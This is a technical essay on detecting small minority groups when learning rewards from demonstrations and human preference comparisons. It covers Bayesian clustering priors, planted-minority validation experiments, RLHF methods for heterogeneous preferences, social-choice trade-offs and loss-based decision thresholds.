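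The hierarchical version was more sensitive than the separate fits in the three samples with the fewest engineered cells. The separate fits also tended to misclassify cells as target-specific when they had little or no CD3, a marker that T cells normally carry. In simulated data, a separate fit absorbed a cluster of five observations into a large neighbour, although the same cluster was clearly visible in other samples. The hierarchical fit recovered it as a distinct peak.

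Cron and colleagues see no lower limit in principle to the size of a detectable cluster, but they say that an expert is needed to tell signal from background in groups of three to five cells among 100,000. Given the split odds at α = 1, five cells among 100,000 must each supply about 10.9 nats, which a distance of 4.7 standard deviations provides in the Gaussian model. Several good markers together can separate cell types by that much, but a handful of noisy choices between two routes usually can't separate demonstrators that well. The hierarchical approach carries over to demonstrators more directly, because when several crowds contain the same minority, fitting them together lets each crowd contribute evidence about the minority's reward.

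Subsampling can help or hurt, depending on who is left out. *FlowAtlas*, which presents an interactive analysis tool, warns that random down-sampling can miss rare cells. Its example is a subset making up 0.69% of natural killer cells, another kind of immune cell. The tool, which uses all the data, found the subset, but a standard pipeline at its chosen settings did not separate it. Likewise, keeping a random 20 of the hundred demonstrators would lose all five minority members 32% of the time.

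Targeted subsampling keeps the unusual cases and discards some of the ordinary ones. Keeping the five and a random 20 of the majority would reduce the penalty for the partition from 19.7 nats to 12.3. But if the learner chooses people because they behave unusually and then tests for a group using the same behaviour, it will find groups that don't exist. It should select people using some of their demonstrations and test the group on the others. The minority's share of the subsample is also not an estimate of its share of the population.

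### Planting a minority in the data

Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations can run a similar experiment by adding simulated demonstrators with a known reward to their data. Biologists already have tools for this kind of experiment. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* describes software that generates realistic flow cytometry data with a chosen effect in a chosen cell population.

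1. Fit the majority's reward and rationality parameter to the real demonstrations.
2. Choose a minority reward that would matter if the learner missed it, and a group size m.
3. Simulate m people with that reward, giving each one J demonstrations from the same starting points as the real people.
4. Replace m randomly chosen real demonstrators with the simulated ones, so that n stays at 100.
5. Rerun the whole analysis with the same prior, sampler, run length and summary, but without telling the learner who is simulated.
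6. Count a detection if the analysis reports a separate group by a rule fixed in advance and most of its members are the planted people.
7. Repeat with new simulated people, and then vary m, J and α.

The control uses the same procedure but gives the m simulated people the majority's reward. Any group the rule reports is then a false alarm, unless the real data already contain a minority. The control includes simulated people because real people don't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The learner might therefore separate the planted people because they are simulated, and without this control the researcher would attribute the separation to their reward. A second control with only real demonstrators shows how often the analysis reports a group in the original data.

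The detection rate should be plotted against J, with one curve for each m and one panel for each α, alongside the false-alarm rate for the same settings. With 100 repetitions, the standard error of a detection rate near 50% is five percentage points. If none of 100 control runs produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

The earlier calculations indicate what the curve for m = 5 should look like. With α = 1 and choice probabilities of 80% and 20%, the correct partition scores higher than the merged one in about 40% of data sets at five choices per person, 60% at six, 85% at seven and 95% at eight. Raising α to 10 should shift the curve left by about 0.6 choices per person, and the control runs would show how many more false alarms it causes. More choices would be needed if the rule required the posterior to put high probability on the right group of five, or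 if the reward had more weights.

With a planted group, the researcher can also find out why the analysis missed it by scoring the correct partition directly. If the correct partition scores higher than everything the sampler visited, longer runs or split–merge moves may help. If the sampler visited it often but the report shows one cluster, the problem is in how the samples were summarized. If it scores well below the merged partition, the researcher needs more demonstrations, or tasks in which the two rewards lead to different choices.

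A high detection rate applies only to the kind of minority that the researcher simulated. If the analysis finds 95% of planted groups that prefer the right-hand route, a report of one cluster is good evidence against a real group of that size with that preference, but it provides little evidence about whether five people differ from the majority in a way that never shows up in the recorded tasks.

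## Whose preferences does the learner represent when a small group is absorbed?

When the posterior absorbs five people into a cluster of a hundred, the learner fits one reward to everybody's choices. Suppose 95 people take the left-hand route 80% of the time and the other five take it 20% of the time. If β is 1, the reward for going left is 1.39 higher than the reward for going right for each of the 95, and 1.39 lower for each of the five. Together they go left 77% of the time, so the learner fits a reward for left that is log(0.77/0.23), or 1.21, higher than the reward for right.

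The minority's choices weaken the preference attributed to everyone by 0.18, but the learner still recommends the left-hand route. Stronger preferences in the minority would hardly have changed this, because a person's choices can move the pooled rate only so far, however much the outcome matters to that person. Even if the five had never gone left, the pooled rate would have been 76% and the fitted gap 1.15.

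The posterior can still be tightly concentrated around this reward. With three choices per person, too few to separate the five, the 95% credible interval for the gap is 0.94 to 1.48. The minority's true gap is 19 standard errors below the estimate of 1.21. As long as the learner keeps a single reward, adding people only narrows the interval around that estimate.

Whether absorption does any harm depends on what the learner uses the reward for. The hundred true gaps average 1.25 in favour of the left-hand route, so a system that must send everyone the same way does best on average by choosing left. Absorption matters if the system could have sent people different ways, or if the minority has much more at stake. If the five preferred the right by more than 26.3, which is 19 times the others' preference for the left, the average would favour the right, but the pooled fit would still favour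 the left.

### Early results from language models

Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward to the comparisons, and train the language model to give answers with high rewards. They usually model the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to two options.

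Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made it. They prove that when hidden context is present, a single fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one drawn at random. In their main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

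Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons from people who had been told to prefer either helpful answers or harmless ones. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected the mixture without any information about it, but it doesn't show who disagrees. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports that, in a toy problem with four types of annotator, the method detected the spread but couldn't separate the types.

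Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a lower bound on how badly a single reward fits a particular group. If the reward is linear in features of length at most D, its parameters differ from the group's own by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D).

Here η is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. In the two-route example, ε is 0.6 and D can be 1/2, so the bound is 0.29 for the minority and 0.015 for the majority. The actual differences are 2.59 and 0.18. The bound correctly implies that the smaller group fares worse, but it is very loose.

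A second theorem translates this into a gap between the reward a group gets from the shared model and the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But when groups want incompatible things, any shared model, including the one they propose, leaves such a gap for at least one group.

Their experiments show more clearly what happens to a minority. The researchers had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. The last column is calculated from their figures by weighting each group's accuracy by its size.

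| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. But accuracy weighted by group size was about the same as when the groups were equal, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

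The remedy first sorts people into a preset number of groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward that best fits all their comparisons and then refitting the rewards. It then trains the language model to maximize the reward of whichever group is currently worst off, a rule known as max–min. Across three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the max–min model's answers to the original model's answers 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% or 46% for a single reward trained at 10:1. The majority did no worse. Each rate comes from only 50 prompts, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistency across the three pairs is better evidence than any single figure.

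These results don't show that the method can find a small group, because each group in the clustering test had 30 training users and the learner was given the number of groups (two). Max–min also protects only the groups the learner has found. If it has absorbed the five into the crowd, there is only one group to protect, so max–min recommends the same route as before.

### What a learner needs to know

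Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a response that 90% of people slightly prefer and 10% find offensive. It has a reward of 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, while the alternative has a reward of 0.5 for everyone. The offensive response has the lower average reward, −0.1, but it wins 56% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks it first. They prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

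The pooled ranking also depends on which options people compare. Using rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option was offered could change the ranking for 20% of the questions. *The Sign Estimator* argues that standard pooling can also give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Knowing that the same person made two comparisons is enough for a partial correction, because it lets the learner estimate how much rewards vary between people. For the full solution, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward to each type and averaging the rewards, but this works only if the learner can distinguish the types.

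Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose. They divide the best achievable average by the average the method delivers, and call the worst case over all populations its distortion. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

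At β = 5 this is 2.5, so in some populations the method achieves only about 39% of what is possible. They do not think people can be clustered in this setting, because nothing links one comparison to another.

The same lower bound holds for RLHF when people make several comparisons, but RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that bound when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, comes close to the bound without finding any groups. But this protects only the average, which can be high even when a method ignores five people in a hundred.

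Some recent data sets contain enough comparisons per person to make clustering plausible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which 3,603 annotators in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each. For a 5% minority, each person would need to make at least six comparisons if one type chose a given option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and 58 if the rates were 60% and 40%. The median of 67 is well above the first number and slightly above the second. If only one comparison in ten separated the types at 80% to 20%, the median annotator would supply about seven useful comparisons, just over the six needed. A reward model for language has far more than one weight, so the real requirement is higher.

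Many data sets don't allow clustering at all. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference data sets include several people's judgments of the same items and link each label to its annotator. The widely used HelpSteer2 includes no annotator identities. The paper also shows that aggregation can hide disagreement, since two pools of annotators differed substantially on individual items but ranked six language models identically.

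Asking people to compare three answers at a time may also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that comparisons between two answers are too limited for this purpose and that learners need ternary preferences.

### Is merging small groups a choice about who benefits?

In borderline cases, the prior determines whether the five get their own reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that learning from people with different values implicitly applies a social choice rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats differences between people as part of what a system should learn, and argues against averaging them away as noise. By this reasoning, choosing a prior that merges rare groups is a distributional choice, and whoever makes it should state and justify it.

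One reply is that merging limits estimation error. If each person has made five choices and the learner goes by each person's own record, it will send about 5.8 people the wrong way on average, 5.5 from the majority and 0.3 from the minority. If it sends everyone left, it will be wrong only for the five people in the minority. With so little data, not merging leads to slightly more mistakes in total, and nearly all of them affect the majority.

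Much apparent disagreement is also noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally noisy, people who chose their preferred answer 80% of the time would produce this rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice can hide indifference. A pooled rate of 77% going left could come from a crowd in which 54% always go left, 46% don't care and toss a coin, and nobody prefers the right-hand route.

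Some small clusters may be deliberate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can have an incentive to misreport their preferences under a Borda count. A rule that protects small groups creates another incentive to misreport. Perfect consistency is strong evidence under the Boltzmann rule, and it is easy to fake. Five people who agree to turn right every time need only three choices each to make a separate cluster competitive, compared with six each for five sincere people who turn right 80% of the time.

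The last objection is that finding a group doesn't determine how much weight its interests should get. The table compares four rules for the running example. The first three assume that the system can't tell which group a traveller belongs to, so it must send every traveller left with the same probability.

| Rule | Chance of being sent left | Majority on preferred route | Minority on preferred route | All travellers |
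|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| In proportion to group size | 95% | 95% | 5% | 90.5% |
| Max–min | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate recommendations | depends on group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a version of the proportional rule. Max–min gives the five as much influence as the other 95, which makes a false or dishonest cluster very harmful. Under the average rule, five dishonest people have only 5% of the weight.

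Shirali and colleagues also object to max–min because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to both of the minority's rewards would leave every choice unchanged, but the majority would then be the worst-off group, and max–min would send everyone left. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. A supporter of max–min can fix the scale by setting each group's worst route to zero, as the table does, but no one can verify from comparisons that this scale is right. Shirali and colleagues recommend the plain average but consider the choice a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

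Error, noise and manipulation are good reasons not to open a cluster on weak evidence, but they don't show that the Dirichlet process sets the right threshold or that absorbing a real group is harmless. The demand for justification is therefore reasonable, but changing the prior is a poor way to meet it. The prior should describe how common small groups are, and the harm of missing one should be considered in the decision that follows.

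### Alternatives to hard groups

A learner can avoid the choice between splitting and merging by giving each person a reward of their own. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that most people supply too little data for a separate model, so methods of this kind describe everyone's reward with a few shared dimensions. A simpler approach is partial pooling, which averages a person's own estimate with the population's:

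estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population mean, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the sampling variance of a person's own estimate. Someone with few demonstrations has a large V, so the population mean gets most of the weight.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this to how 1,394 people used a 0–100 rating scale. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one scale for everyone, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. In a related test on pairwise comparisons, the fit improved on average, but the median change was close to zero because a few people with unusual scales accounted for most of the gain.

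This method would not help the five, because it only stretches or shifts a shared reward, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. Giving each person their own β, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a common approach, has the same limitation. If β can't be negative, the best fit for someone who usually turns right is β = 0, which treats that person as choosing at random.

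Partial pooling of the reward itself can reverse the order, though slowly. Suppose the learner knows that the hundred gaps have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and treats them as normally distributed. The table shows its estimate for a minority member who turns right 80% of the time.

| Choices by this person | Weight on own record (ω) | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
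| 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −0.17 |
| 50 | 0.74 | −0.71 |

With partial pooling, the recommendation changes after about 16 choices, compared with the six that make a separate cluster competitive. Partial pooling is slower because the true gap, −1.39, is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the learner has to overcome that distance using each person's choices alone, whereas a cluster combines the records of all five. But with partial pooling, every choice affects the estimate. After five choices, the learner already estimates that this person's preference for the left is about half as strong as the average.

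A learner can also learn a distribution over rewards without sorting people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this without recording who made each comparison. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's reward from a few examples, even when rewards vary continuously across the population.

A good distribution over rewards helps a lot when a person has given few demonstrations. If the learner knows that 5% of people have the minority's reward, two right turns raise a newcomer's probability of belonging to that group from 5% to 46%, and a third raises it to 77%. But this works only if the learner's distribution includes the minority's reward, which it must learn from repeated choices by earlier members of the group or from some other source. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*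 (2026), for example, adds coarse quality labels to the comparisons to determine the distribution.

### Acting on a split that is probably false

Reporting the MAP partition also implies a choice of loss function. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) points out that the most probable partition is the best choice when every wrong partition is equally bad. Under that loss, absorbing all five people is no worse than misplacing one.

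Binder's loss with unequal penalties is more flexible. According to *Loss-based Objective and Penalizing Priors for Model Selection Problems* (2023), such penalties can reduce surplus clusters, but only if the penalty for wrongly joining a pair is lower. Keeping a small group separate requires a higher one.

Pairs are still only a rough measure of harm, so it is better to state the losses for the people affected. Let p be the posterior probability that the five really are a separate group. If missing a real group costs L_miss and acting on a false one costs L_false, the learner should act when

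p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

Suppose that p is 30%. In the two-route example, sending someone the wrong way causes a loss of 1.39 whichever group they belong to, so the threshold is 50% and the learner should send the five left. With the offensive response described by Shirali and colleagues, showing it to someone who finds it offensive causes a loss of 10.5 compared with the alternative, while withholding it from someone who likes it causes a loss of 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The expected loss per person is 3.15 if the learner shows the response and 0.35 if it withholds it, so it should withhold the response from the five, even though there is a 70% chance that they are not a separate group.

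Having a low-loss option, such as asking the five which route they want, also lowers the threshold. If asking carries a loss of 0.1 per person, it is better than sending them left whenever p exceeds about 7%. At 30%, the expected loss is 2.1 for sending all five left, 4.9 for sending them right and 0.5 for asking.

However, unequal losses can't make up for a lack of data. In the offensive-response example, the loss from a miss is 21 times the loss from a false alarm, which offsets only log 21, or 3.0 nats, of evidence against the group. To offset posterior odds of 10 nats against the group, the loss from a miss would have to be 22,000 times the loss from a false alarm. Multiplying α by 21 would offset the same 3.0 nats but produce more false clusters. Keeping the losses out of the prior lets someone who disagrees about them use the same posterior.

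The learner can also collect more evidence from the people it is unsure about. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited budget for human feedback between groups, given explicit priorities about whose welfare matters most. At choice probabilities of 80% and 20%, three more choices from each of the five demonstrators would supply about 12 nats of evidence on average, for the group if it is real and against it if it isn't.
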